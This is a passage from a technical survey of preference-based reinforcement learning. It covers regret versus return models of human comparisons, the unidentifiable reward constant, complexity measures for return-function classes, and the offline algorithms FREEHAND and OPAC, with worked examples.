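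Knox and colleagues also trained reward functions on subsets of the data. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret-based learner reached near-optimal performance more often than the return-based one. With 180 or more, both always reached it. When the researchers removed the clips that ended early, the regret-based learner still scored 0.999, while the return-based one scored −12.7.

The study is good evidence that return alone doesn't explain how people judge short clips, but it probably exaggerates how much this matters in ordinary data. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagreed. They also taught all participants the same reward function and excluded almost two-thirds of them.

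### When a learner mistakes advantage for reward

Most reward-learning programs are designed as if people compare clips by their returns, whether or not they do. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a program learns when people compare clips by regret instead. Training with the usual loss fits a number to each step so that the difference between two clips' totals predicts which clip people prefer. If people respond to total advantage, the best-fitting numbers are the optimal advantages, which the program then uses as if they were rewards.

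This mistake can be harmless. In the corridor, the advantage is 0 for driving and −1 for waiting, so a robot that treats advantages as rewards will always drive, even though the bonus at the door has disappeared. The same holds in other tasks, whatever the discount. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0 and all the others have negative advantages, so the highest possible total is 0, and a policy achieves it only by choosing optimal actions.

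Mistaking advantages for rewards can even make learning easier, because advantages are a shaped form of the true reward, with V\* as the potential. In 100 test tasks, a standard algorithm learned faster from the estimated advantages than from the true rewards. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be why return-based training works so well, even though it describes people poorly.

However, if the learner fits the advantages as free numbers, equal-length clips determine them only up to a constant added to every step. If the learner happens to add 2 to each, driving earns 2 and waiting earns 1. The robot can then collect an unlimited total by waiting. Estimation errors can cause a similar problem.

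The robot can avoid this by choosing the action with the highest estimated advantage in its current state instead of maximising the total. Adding the same number to all the estimates doesn't change which is highest. But this rule is safe only if people judge regret. Under the true rewards for the corridor, driving and waiting both earn −1 when the robot is three cells away, so a robot that looked only at the next reward would have no reason to drive.

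The 2023 experiments compared the two ways of using the estimates in 1,080 training runs on 90 small grids. Performance differed in 75 runs. In 73 of them, the researchers could predict which method would do better from the estimated rewards around loops, which are paths that return to their starting state. A robot that maximises its total estimated reward never finishes the episode if some loop has a positive total, and always finishes if every loop has a negative total. Which behaviour is better depends on whether the true task calls for finishing.

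Including clips that ended early brought the highest estimate in each state closer to the correct value of 0, but not exactly to it. Knox and colleagues warn that even with these clips, a return-based learner often acquires an arbitrary bias towards or against finishing.

### Learning the policy directly

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, found a way to remove the constant and the reward function together. They use maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which a policy earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied as well as for its return. If α is the weight on this bonus and A\* takes the bonus into account, the optimal policy satisfies

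A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a | s).

The learner can therefore put the policy's own log-probabilities into the regret model in place of the advantages:

P(segment 1 ≻ segment 2) = σ(α Σ₁ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) − α Σ₂ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ)),

where Σ₁ and Σ₂ run over the steps of the two segments. It adjusts the policy until these probabilities match people's answers and never estimates a reward.

The probabilities of all the actions in a state must add up to 1, and this fixes the constant. Suppose α = 1 and the robot drives with probability 0.731 and waits with probability 0.269. The logarithms are −0.313 and −1.313. Adding 2 to both would leave their difference at 1, but the probabilities would become 5.40 and 1.99, which don't add up to 1. Hejna and colleagues prove that, with unlimited answers from people who follow the regret model, the method finds the optimal policy.

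They tested it on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using computer-generated preference labels based on regret. When each clip appeared in only one comparison, the method beat earlier ones on five of the six tasks if it was given object positions directly. With the same kind of data but images as input, it performed comparably to a method that learns a reward function first. It trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and used less than a quarter as many parameters.

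Results with real human answers were more mixed. With 100 human comparisons for a simulated one-legged robot, contrastive preference learning scored 109 and the reward-based method scored 89. With 500 comparisons for a two-legged walker, the scores were 48 and 72. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the walker answers may not have followed the regret model, because a single person made them using rules planned in advance. Contrastive preference learning also requires knowing how the rater discounts the future. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on its loss.

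### What the regret model asks of raters

A rater who follows the regret model must recognise an optimal decision, which is hard in an unfamiliar task. The rater must also ignore luck, preferring someone who declines a bad bet to someone who takes it and wins. Knox and colleagues acknowledge both demands and expect that training and question wording could influence how people judge.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in similar grid games, again with people who had already learned the reward function. Their control groups received no instruction to follow either model. The table shows how often these groups chose the clip with the higher return and how often they chose the one with the lower regret.

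| Control group | Matched return | Matched regret |
|---|---|---|
| 42 people, asked which clip showed better behaviour | 48.6% | 55.9% |
| 10 people, asked which path they preferred | 53.7% | 68.8% |
| 9 people, asked the same question | 54.8% | 69.9% |
| 10 people, asked about a different game | 60.0% | 72.9% |

Regret does better in every group, but it still fails to predict 27% to 44% of the answers. The last three groups are also very small.

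People's judgments were easy to influence. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" raised agreement with return from 54.8% to 65.2%. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" had no clear effect on agreement with regret. Training people to calculate return or regret raised agreement with the chosen measure to about 75%. When people then judged a different game, training in return still helped but training in regret did not, perhaps because the calculation had tired them.

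Training people to judge return didn't solve the problem of the missing constant. In the main training experiment, a return-based learner did worse with their answers than with the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the return model's failure to identify the reward function. Answers that follow the model more closely still contain no information about the constant.

The regret model also assumes that the machine will act optimally after the clip ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, question this with the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Suppose the two roads are the 3-step and 10-step routes, and falling off the cliff subtracts another 50 from the return. A perfect driver should take the short road. A driver who falls 20% of the time has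 an expected return of about −13 on the short road and −10 on the long one. If raters prefer clips of the short road because they imagine a perfect driver, they may train an imperfect driver to take that road and sometimes fall.

Dandekar and colleagues replace A\* with the advantage under the policy the rater expects the machine to follow. In their human study, changing what raters believed about the machine's abilities significantly changed their answers. In simulations, the best results usually came from raters whose beliefs were close to what the machine could learn to do. It is still right to assume optimal behaviour if the answers are unlimited and free of mistakes and the learner can represent any policy.

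A learner that assumes all clips come from optimal policies may attribute a bad result to chance when a poor policy caused it. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) therefore labels each clip with the policy that produced it. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies regret to language models, including feedback on intermediate reasoning steps. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between return and regret that takes future rewards into account with fewer assumptions about the rater.

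Marklund and Van Roy offer another alternative in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024). In their model, people judge a clip by its return plus the value they expect from its final state, and this expectation may be wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a similar model. Letting the expected values differ from the true ones makes the model more realistic, but it brings back the problem of the per-step constant. If nothing ties the expected values to the step rewards, adding c to every step's reward still cancels when two clips have the same length. We would again need clips of different lengths to tell whether the machine should hurry to the goal or avoid it.

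## Choosing a class of return functions when only differences count

Theorems about learning from comparisons usually assume that the true return function is in the learner's return function class, which is the set of candidates the learner searches. The number of comparisons required grows with the size of this class. Comparisons of complete trajectories can't distinguish a return function R from R + c for any constant c, so both the assumption and the measure of size need adjusting.

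### Members that differ by a constant

For each return function R in a class ℛ, let ΔR be the function of trajectory pairs

ΔR(τ₁, τ₂) = R(τ₁) − R(τ₂).

The difference class Δℛ is the set of all these pair functions. R and R + c have the same ΔR, so they count as one hypothesis. Suppose we take 100 functions, no two of which differ by a constant, and add ten different constants to each. The resulting class has 1,000 members, but its difference class has only 100. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) states its guarantee in terms of Δℛ for this reason. The bound contains the natural logarithm of the number of members, which in this example is 4.6 for the difference class and 6.9 for the original class.

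*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the class is realisable, meaning that it contains the true return function R\*, and that every return in the class lies between 0 and some number r_max. Taken literally, these assumptions exclude the corridor, because a walk with three waits there has a return of −1.

In fact it is enough for the class to contain some shifted copy R′ = R\* + c. R\* and R′ predict the same answers, so a theorem that assumes R′ is the truth still applies. The theorem then limits how far the learned policy π̂ falls short of the best policy π\*, and the constant cancels from that shortfall:

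J′(π\*) − J′(π̂) = J(π\*) − J(π̂).

In the corridor, a walk of T steps has a return of 5 − T. The class of functions aT, which has no bonus at the door, does not contain 5 − T, but it does contain −T, which is 5 lower for every walk. Leaving out the bonus therefore doesn't change the return differences if every trajectory ends at the same door. A class that allows only −2 or −3 per step gets the differences wrong, and adding a constant to every return cannot correct them.

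The requirement is even weaker when raters only compare answers y to the same prompt x, because these comparisons leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt. The class then only needs to contain R\*(x, y) + c(x) for some function c.

### A constant feature drops out

Linear classes make the missing level easy to see. Describe each trajectory by a list of numbers φ(τ), its features, and let the return be a weighted sum R(τ) = θ · φ(τ). For complete walks in the corridor, the features can be (1, T) and the weights (b, a), where b is the bonus and a is the reward per step. The true weights are (5, −1). The features of two walks differ by

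φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₂) = (0, T₁ − T₂),

so the bonus is multiplied by zero in every comparison.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, measure errors in a way that takes account of this. They multiply each feature difference by its own transpose and average the results over the n comparisons in the dataset D:

Σ_D = (1/n) Σ (φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₂))(φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₂))ᵀ.

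The size of an error e in the weights is then √(eᵀΣ_D e), which is the root-mean-square error in the return differences between the trajectories that people compared.

If people compare each pair of the walks of three, four and five steps equally often, the squared differences in length are 1, 1 and 4, with an average of 2. The matrix Σ_D has rows (0, 0) and (0, 2), so it is singular (it has no inverse). An estimate that is wrong by 100 for the bonus and by 0.1 for the reward per step has an error of √(2 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.14, to which the bonus contributes nothing. This measure of error is called a semi-norm because a nonzero error can have size zero.

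The same idea works for classes that aren't linear. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, consider pairs of trajectories drawn independently from one distribution. They show that the average squared error in the return difference is twice the variance of the error in the return:

E[(ΔR̂ − ΔR\*)²] = 2 Var(R̂ − R\*).

If R̂ is 100 too high for every trajectory, this variance is zero.

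Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-likelihood estimate satisfies

eᵀ(Σ_D + λI)e ≤ C² [(d + log(1/δ)) / (s²n) + λB²],

where d is the number of features, s is a lower bound on the slope of the link, B is an upper limit on the length of the weight vector, C is a constant and I is the identity matrix. The analyst chooses λ. A positive λ makes the matrix invertible, so the bound appears to cover the bonus as well. But with the value of λ that they suggest for singular matrices, the two terms in the bracket are equal, and the bound on the error in the bonus works out at √2 CB for every n. More answers never reduce it, because this limit comes entirely from the assumption that the weights are no longer than B.

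To make the weights identifiable, Zhu and colleagues require them to sum to zero. This works well when each trajectory has its own feature, because the weights are then the returns and the constraint is the one statisticians usually use. It also fixes the level of the returns when the features are (1, T). If a is −1, then b must be 1, and the three walks have returns of −2, −3 and −4.

With other features, requiring the weights to add up to zero can exclude the true return function. Suppose the features are the number of slips and the number of waits, and each slip or wait lowers the return by 1. The true weights (−1, −1) add up to −2. Weights that add up to zero would give slips and waits opposite effects, which people's answers would contradict. Adding a constant feature solves the problem, since the weights (2, −1, −1) add up to zero and give the right differences.

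When raters compare only answers to the same prompt, every feature that depends on the prompt alone cancels out of the difference in returns. A model with ten such features, like the prompt's length and its language, has at least ten weights that the comparisons cannot determine.

### Fixing the level by convention

Besides setting one return or the average return to zero, an analyst can limit the range of the returns or use weight decay, a ridge penalty on the weights instead of the returns. The table shows these conventions applied to the direct walk and the walks with one and two waits.

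| Convention | Returns |
|---|---|
| The direct walk has return 0 | 0, −1, −2 |
| The three returns average 0 | 1, 0, −1 |
| All returns lie between 0 and 5 | anything from 2, 1, 0 to 5, 4, 3 |
| Weight decay with features (1, T) | about −3, −4, −5 |
| Weight decay with features (1, T − 4) | about 1, 0, −1 |

Setting a reference trajectory's return to zero works for any class, including one with infinitely many trajectories. Setting the average return to zero requires choosing which trajectories to include. If we add a walk with three waits to the list, the average of the original returns falls from 1 to 0.5, so the direct walk's normalised return rises from 1 to 1.5, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

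The convention also affects how precise each return appears. With 100 comparisons of each pair, the direct walk's return has a standard error of 0 if that walk is the reference and about 0.12 if the returns average zero. The difference between the direct walk and the walk with one wait has a standard error of 0.19 under both conventions.

Weight decay sets the level as a side effect. The loss doesn't depend on the weight of the constant feature, so even a tiny penalty sends that weight to zero. The resulting level depends on how the other features are coded, as the last two rows show. The penalty also shrinks the differences slightly. In a neural network, the last layer's bias acts as a constant feature. Developers who care about the level usually centre the scores in a separate step.

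A bounded range usually leaves some freedom. If the true returns run from m to M, a shift by c keeps them between 0 and r_max whenever

−m ≤ c ≤ r_max − M.

This interval has width r_max − (M − m), where M − m is the spread of the true returns. The three walks have a spread of 2, so the width is 3 when r_max = 5 and 0 when r_max = 2. When r_max = 1, the class contains no shifted copy of the true returns.

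### When an assumption supplies the level

With r_max = 2, a learner with unlimited comparisons of these three walks would estimate their returns as 2, 1 and 0 regardless of their true level, because the bounds determine the level.

A restricted class can hide this more thoroughly by tying the level to something that comparisons do determine. For example, one class might contain the functions a(T − 10) and another the functions a(T − 5). Neither has a free constant, so in both classes unlimited comparisons leave a single function, with a = −1. The direct walk then has a return of 7 in the first class and 2 in the second. Yet both classes have the same difference class, which consists of the functions a(T₁ − T₂), so no comparison of complete walks could favour one over the other. Choosing the first class means assuming that a ten-step walk is worth nothing, and choosing the second means assuming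 this of a five-step walk. The level is as reliable as the grounds for that assumption, which may be good, for instance if someone knows how long a delivery can take before it stops being worthwhile.

### Measuring the size of a class

Most useful classes are infinite, so theorists measure their size by how many functions it takes to approximate every member. The ε-covering number is the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class is within ε of one of them. The covering number of a class of return functions also counts differences that comparisons can't detect. For example, covering the class of R\* and all its shifts by constants between 0 and 100 with ε = 0.1 takes 500 functions, although all its members predict the same answers.

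Zhan and colleagues instead measure the size of the class by the choice probabilities its functions produce. A bracket is a pair of functions, one never above the other, that are at most ε apart for every pair of trajectories. The bracketing number is the smallest number of brackets needed for each return function in the class to have its choice probabilities inside at least one bracket. R\* and its shifts need only one. For linear returns with a logistic link, the logarithm of the bracketing number grows at most in proportion to d log(BL/ε), where L is the largest length of a feature vector. A constant feature increases d by 1 without adding new predictions, so an analyst can leave it out.

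Another measure, the eluder dimension, is useful when the learner chooses its own questions. Russo and Van Roy introduced it in 2013. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it informally as the longest sequence of adversarially chosen points that one must observe to estimate a function accurately everywhere else. For a difference class, the points are pairs of trajectories. A new pair z is ε-independent of earlier pairs z₁, …, zₙ if two members f and f′ of the class satisfy

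√(Σ (f(zᵢ) − f′(zᵢ))²) ≤ ε, but f(z) − f′(z) > ε.

In other words, the two functions nearly agree on all the earlier pairs but disagree on the new one. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which every pair is independent of the pairs before it, at a single scale of at least ε.

How many questions are informative depends on their order, and the eluder dimension assumes the worst order. Suppose the learner has estimated the return difference between the direct walk and the walk with one wait to within 0.1. Its estimate for the direct walk against a walk with ten waits could still be wrong by 1, so a question about that pair is informative. If the learner starts with the ten-wait pair instead and estimates that difference to within 0.1, this determines the effect of one wait on the return to within 0.01, and a question about the one-wait pair adds almost nothing.

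The next table compares these measures for the class that consists of R\* and its shifts.

| Measure | What it is applied to | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Covering number, ε = 0.1 | Returns | 500 |
| Bracketing number | Choice probabilities | 1 |
| Eluder dimension | Returns | 1 |
| Eluder dimension | Return differences | 0 |
| Eluder dimension | Choice probabilities | 0 |

Yang and colleagues assume that the difference class has a finite eluder dimension. Chen and colleagues apply the eluder dimension to choice probabilities instead, so their bound depends on the slope of the link. For d features of trajectory pairs, the bound is proportional to d times r², ignoring logarithmic factors, where r is the link's steepest slope divided by its flattest. With a logistic link, r² is about 1,400 if return differences go up to 5 and about 30 million if they go up to 10.

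Later papers refine these measures. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) proves that, for a class of preference functions, the eluder dimension equals another common measure, the sequential extrapolation coefficient, up to constant and logarithmic factors. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) allows the error on pairs already compared to be measured differently from the error on the new pair. In the setting of Shi and colleagues, having M sources judge the same trajectories reduces the regret from learning the comparison function by a factor of √M, but not the regret from learning how the environment responds to actions, because extra judgments provide no extra trajectories.

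### What a wide range of returns costs

When theorists measure a class by its return differences, the slope of the link enters their bounds through a separate constant, κ. Zhan and colleagues define it as the inverse of the link's smallest slope over all return differences from −r_max to r_max. The logistic link is flattest at the ends of this interval, so

κ = 2 + exp(r_max) + exp(−r_max).

| Range of returns, r_max | κ |
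|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 9.5 |
| 5 | about 150 |
| 10 | about 22,000 |

The constant κ bounds the error in return differences in terms of the error in choice probabilities. If F is the link and x and y are two return differences within the range, then |x − y| ≤ κ |F(x) − F(y)|. When r_max is 5, an error of 0.001 in a probability can mean an error of up to 0.15 in the return difference. When r_max is 10, the bound is 22, which is no restriction because two differences between −10 and 10 can't be more than 20 apart.

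In the guarantee of Zhan and colleagues, the number of answers grows with κ², so increasing the range from 5 to 10 multiplies it by about 21,000. Part of this increase comes from the method of proof. Ren and Xie use the curvature of the logistic loss instead of the conversion above, and their number of answers grows with κ, apart from smaller factors, so the same change of range multiplies it by about 146.

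Even a single factor of κ describes the worst pair of trajectories, and a dataset may contain more informative pairs. Measuring a return difference of 10 directly, with a standard error of 0.1, would take about 2.2 million answers. If nine other trajectories divide that difference into steps of 1, the learner can measure the ten steps and add them up, which takes about 51,000 answers in total.

κ also depends on the range that the learner allows, which may be much wider than the true one. The three walks have a spread of 2, but a learner that allows returns from 0 to 10 has a κ of 22,000 instead of 9.5. It can avoid this by limiting the return differences directly, which requires no assumption about their level. A limit that is too tight would exclude the truth.

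Definitions of κ vary between papers, so their bounds aren't directly comparable. Yang and colleagues evaluate the slope at twice the largest return. This is appropriate for returns between −5 and 5, which can differ by 10, but returns between 0 and 5 never differ by more than 5. For those, their definition gives a κ of 22,000 when 150 would be enough. Zhu and colleagues evaluate the slope at BL in their theorem for pairs, although returns between −BL and BL can differ by 2BL. They use 2BL when they split longer rankings into pairs.

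The constant matters especially when trajectories are long. Ren and Xie consider episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, so returns can reach H. They conclude that, up to constants of the preference model, comparisons preserve the main dependence on H that they prove for numerical scores. With a noise parameter of 1, one of those constants is √(1 + 2κ), which is about 210 for H = 10 and about 31,000 for H = 20. So the result is reassuring only if return differences stay moderate as episodes get longer, or if raters become proportionally noisier.

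### Steps, whole trajectories and pairs

The narrowest of the common classes contains only sums of step rewards. Suppose a robot's true return is 1 if it inspects both of two rooms, A and B, and 0 otherwise. If each inspection earns its own reward, inspecting room B must raise the return by the same amount whether or not the robot has inspected room A. But the true increase is 1 if it has inspected room A and 0 if it hasn't, so no such sum fits. A return shift can't fix this, because it leaves the differences unchanged.

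Zhan and colleagues instead allow the return to be any function of the whole trajectory. They point out that common benchmarks for language generation score whole responses. With such a return, the best policy may depend on the past as well as the current state. For example, a robot in room B needs to remember whether it has been to room A if that affects the return.

With this freedom, the number of trajectories a learner needs can grow exponentially with their length. Ren and Xie analyse tasks in which a trajectory's return is 1 if all H steps succeed and 0 otherwise. They prove that, even in a deterministic environment with good data, a learner may need at least 2^(H−2) trajectories labelled with their outcomes to bring its expected shortfall below 1/8. For 20 steps, that is about 262,000 trajectories. Using comparisons instead can't reduce this number, because anyone who knew the outcomes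 could generate the comparison answers. Each comparison involves two trajectories, so the learner would need at least 131,000 comparisons.

Chen and colleagues go further and give up returns altogether. Their class contains functions f of trajectory pairs with values between 0 and 1, and the only general condition is that

f(τ₁, τ₂) + f(τ₂, τ₁) = 1.

This makes f − ½ antisymmetric, so swapping the two trajectories reverses its sign. Applying the link to any return difference gives such a function, but so do cyclic preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The missing constant is no longer a problem, because there is no return to add it to.

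Without returns, there is also no expected return to maximise, so Chen and colleagues look for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every other policy. In a cycle where each preference has probability 0.731, always producing A fails because it usually loses to C. Producing A, B and C with equal probability passes, since it wins exactly half the time against each of them. Chen and colleagues assume that an unbeaten policy exists, and the minimax theorem of game theory guarantees one for finite tasks in which the policy can choose at random. Choosing an unbeaten policy is the policy version of maximal lotteries, the voting rule that Gölz and colleagues recommend for mixed populations.

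An unbeaten policy can be a poor choice even when people do have returns. Suppose a safe action always earns 0, while a risky one earns 1 three times out of four and loses 10 otherwise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the risky action wins a comparison with probability of about 0.75 × 0.731 = 0.548, since the bad outcome adds almost nothing. The risky action is therefore unbeaten, even though its expected return is −1.75. This happens because the link flattens out for large differences, as in the Pell Grant example.

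General pair functions also give up the inference along chains of comparisons. An unrestricted pair function says nothing about pairs that nobody has compared, so the learner needs features that relate one pair to another. One option is a bilinear form,

log-odds = φ(τ₁)ᵀ M φ(τ₂),

where M is an antisymmetric matrix. With features (1, R(τ)) and a suitable M, this equals R(τ₁) − R(τ₂), so a constant feature is useful here even though it drops out of a linear return. With three trajectories spaced evenly around a circle, the same form produces a cycle.

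A general pair function is worthwhile only if people's answers depart far enough from return differences. In Xing's analysis of Chatbot Arena votes, they departed only slightly. For data like these, a class of return functions describes the pooled votes nearly as well as a general pair function could, and needs far fewer comparisons.

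## Learning policies with guarantees by measuring against a reference

Many return functions fit a finite set of comparisons about equally well, and they can disagree about which policy is best. An algorithm with a guarantee therefore keeps a set of plausible return functions and judges each policy against all of them. An offline algorithm, which learns from a fixed dataset, usually judges a policy by its worst case, because no new comparisons will arrive to correct a mistake. This rule is called pessimism. An algorithm that can request new comparisons often uses optimism, which judges a policy by its best case, so that it tries policies that might turn out well. Both rules compare one policy's value under one return function with another policy's value under a different one. Adding a constant to a return function doesn't change how well it fits the comparisons, so the learner must first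 measure both values relative to the same reference.

### Worst cases and best cases need a common zero

Suppose all returns lie between 0 and 10, and a learner must choose among policy D, policy E and a reference policy. Each policy always produces its own fixed trajectory. The answers so far show that D's return minus the reference's is between −5 and 5, and that E's return minus the reference's is between −1 and −0.9. Any three returns between 0 and 10 fit the answers if D's and E's differences from the reference lie in these ranges.

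| Policy | Lowest return | Highest return | Lowest difference from reference | Highest difference from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| E | 0 | 9.1 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Reference | 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

D's return is 0 if the reference's return is 5 and D is worse by 5, and E's return is 0 if the reference's return is 1 and E is worse by 1. A pessimistic learner that compared only returns would rank D and E equally, although D could be worse than the reference by 5 and E by at most 1. An optimistic learner that compared only returns would rank D and the reference equally, at 10, although D could be better than the reference by 5. If returns were unbounded, every worst case would be minus infinity and every best case plus infinity.

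Subtracting the reference's return, computed under the same return function, removes the arbitrary constant. The pessimistic learner then ranks the reference first, E second and D last. The optimistic learner tries D.

The choice of reference can change the decision, because a pessimistic learner switches from its reference only to a policy that is better under every plausible return function. If D were the reference, D would score 0, the old reference −5 and E −6, so the learner would choose D from the same answers. An optimistic learner is less sensitive to this choice in this example, because with D as the reference it would try the old reference, and comparing the two would settle the same question.

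When raters compare only answers to the same prompt, the policy and the reference must also have the same mix of prompts. Suppose half of the policy's prompts are medical questions, but only a fifth of the reference's are. Adding 10 to the return of every medical answer doesn't change which answers raters prefer, but it raises the policy's average return by 5 and the reference's by 2, so the difference between them changes by 3. If the mixes were the same, both averages would rise by the same amount and the difference would stay the same.

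### FREEHAND step by step

Zhan and colleagues build this subtraction into an offline algorithm called FREEHAND. The data are N pairs of trajectories and a person's choice for each pair. The first trajectory in each pair is drawn from a distribution μ₀ and the second from μ₁. In the simplest version, the learner already knows how the environment responds to actions. The algorithm has three steps.

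1. Find the return function in the class that gives the observed choices the highest likelihood.
2. Keep every return function whose log-likelihood is within a margin ζ of that maximum. This is the confidence set.
3. For each policy π, find the return function R in the confidence set that makes J_R(π) − E_ref[R] smallest, where J_R(π) is the policy's expected return under R and E_ref[R] is the average of R over a reference distribution of trajectories. Choose the policy for which this smallest value is largest.

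Suppose a robot has a usual route, which serves as the reference, and two alternatives, F and G. Raters chose F over the usual route in 73 of 100 comparisons and G in all 4 of its comparisons. The likelihood is highest when G is better than the usual route by as much as the class of reward functions allows, so a learner that used the best fit would choose G. With ζ = 2, which corresponds to a 95% confidence interval for a single difference, F is better than the usual route by between 0.56 and 1.46, and G is better by at least 0.43. FREEHAND chooses F because its lower limit is higher. One more win for G would raise its lower limit to 0.71, and FREEHAND would switch to G.

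Given the same answers, an optimistic learner would instead ask about G next, because G's upper limit is far above F's. If the next 20 answers split evenly, G's upper limit would drop to about 1.20, and the learner would then ask about F.

The proof that FREEHAND works is short. Write M_R(π) for J_R(π) − E_ref[R] and M\*(π) for its true value, let π̂ be the policy that FREEHAND chooses, and let π_tar be any target policy we would like to match. If the confidence set contains the true return function, then

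M\*(π̂) ≥ min M_R(π̂) ≥ min M_R(π_tar),

where both minimums run over the confidence set. The first inequality holds because the truth is one of the candidates, and the second because π̂ has the best worst case. The shortfall M\*(π_tar) − M\*(π̂) is therefore at most the error that the least favourable candidate makes about the target. This shortfall equals J(π_tar) − J(π̂), since the reference term cancels. The argument never uses the errors that candidates make about other policies, so the data need to cover only the target.

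### The coverage coefficient and the bound

Having little error on the compared pairs helps only if those pairs resemble the comparison between the target and the reference. Zhan and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient. For a candidate R, let e(τ) = R\*(τ) − R(τ) be its error on a trajectory. The coefficient is

C = max over R of (E_tar[e(τ)] − E_ref[e(τ)]) / √E[(e(τ₀) − e(τ₁))²],

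or zero if this is negative. The top is the error in the target's average return relative to the reference, and the bottom is the root-mean-square error in the return differences that people judged. Adding a constant to R changes neither.

In the corridor, suppose the class consists of the functions aT, where T is the number of steps, and people compare walks of three, four and five steps, each pair equally often. The root-mean-square difference in length between the compared walks is √2. If the target is the direct walk and the reference is the walk with one wait, their lengths differ by 1, so C = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. If the reference has ten waits instead, C rises to 7.1, because the learner must extrapolate from differences of one or two steps to a difference of ten.

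For a class with no structure, C can be much larger. Let C_tr be the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under the target and its probability under μ₀. C is at most √C_tr when μ₁ is the reference. For example, if the target always follows one trajectory, and that trajectory has probability 1% under μ₀, then C_tr is 100 and C is at most 10.

With probability at least 1 − δ, FREEHAND's shortfall satisfies

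J(π_tar) − J(π̂) ≤ C κ √(c log(𝒩/δ) / N),

where κ is the constant for the flattest part of the link, 𝒩 is the bracketing number of the class and c is a universal constant. The number of comparisons needed for a shortfall of ε therefore grows with C²κ²/ε². In the corridor example, moving the reference from one wait to ten multiplies it by 100.

If the target is the reference itself, the numerator is zero and so is C. The bound becomes J(π̂) ≥ J(reference), however few answers the learner has, because the reference scores exactly 0 under every candidate. Any policy that replaces it must have a worst-case score of at least 0, so its true return cannot be lower than the reference's. Zhan and colleagues recommend using μ₁ or μ₀ as the reference, which ensures that the learned policy does at least as well as the behaviour in the data.

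This protection holds only with high probability, and only if the assumed link and return class are right. Doing no worse than the recorded behaviour is a weak guarantee if that behaviour is poor. Estimating the reference's average return from sampled trajectories adds an error that shrinks as 1/√N. When the dynamics are unknown, FREEHAND builds a second confidence set for them and plans for the worst combination from the two sets. The bound then has another term for errors in the dynamics, and this term does not vanish when the target is the reference.

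Algorithms for ordinary offline reinforcement learning sometimes also subtract a reference value, even though they observe the rewards. Zhan and colleagues point out that those algorithms do so for robustness, whereas a learner that has only comparisons does so because it can't measure its uncertainty about a single trajectory's return.

### Data that cover every action but settle nothing

Data that cover individual steps are often enough for ordinary offline reinforcement learning. Let C_sa be the largest ratio between how often the target policy takes an action in a given state at a given time and how often the data do. Zhan and colleagues prove that a small C_sa is not always enough when people judge whole trajectories, even if the return is a sum of step rewards.

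Their example has one state and two actions, a and b, and only the last two actions matter. In the simplest version, half the recorded trajectories end in a then b, and half end in b then a. There are two possible reward functions:

| Last two actions | In the data | Return if a earns 1 and b earns 0 | Return if b earns 1 and a earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | half | 1 | 1 |
| b, a | half | 1 | 1 |
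| a, a | never | 2 | 0 |
| b, b | never | 0 | 2 |

Each action appears half the time at each step, so C_sa is 2. But every recorded trajectory has a return of 1 under both reward functions, so people choose either trajectory in a pair with probability 1/2 in both cases. Numerical scores would not distinguish the two functions either, because every score would be 1. The return differences between recorded and unrecorded trajectories therefore remain ambiguous even after the constant cancels.

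Whatever policy the learner chooses, its shortfalls under the two reward functions add up to 2, so at least one is 1 or more. FREEHAND's coverage coefficient is infinite for the policy that plays a twice, because the two functions give it different returns but do not differ on any recorded pair. In the worst case, that policy's return is 1 lower than that of the recorded behaviour. FREEHAND can therefore stay with the recorded behaviour, which has a return of 1 and a shortfall of 1 under both functions.

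A separate lower bound shows that the dependence on C_tr is also unavoidable in general. Zhan and colleagues consider data drawn from two trajectories. One makes up a share 1/C of the draws, and its return is slightly above or slightly below the other's. Only comparisons between the two are informative. If C is 100, these make up about 2% of the data, and the rest compare a trajectory with itself. For large N, no learner can guarantee a shortfall much smaller than √((C − 1)/N). FREEHAND's bound has nearly the same dependence on C and N.

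### OPAC and coverage of single steps

Ren and Xie nevertheless prove a guarantee that depends on C_sa instead of C_tr. Their algorithm, OPAC, is an actor–critic method. The critic estimates the expected return after each action, and the actor changes the policy to favour actions with high estimates. In the preference version, both trajectories in each pair come from one behaviour policy μ, and the return is a sum of step rewards between 0 and 1 over H steps. The learner starts from a policy that chooses every action with equal probability and then repeats two operations.

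First, it chooses a critic f and a step reward function r together, by minimising the sum of three quantities. One is the policy's estimated improvement on the recorded actions,

Σₕ average of [f(sₕ, π) − f(sₕ, aₕ)],

where f(sₕ, π) is the critic's average rating of the actions that π would take in state sₕ. The others are penalties. One is for a critic whose ratings at successive steps don't fit together with the step rewards, and the other is the usual cross-entropy loss on people's choices. Together, they make the current policy look as bad as the data plausibly allow.

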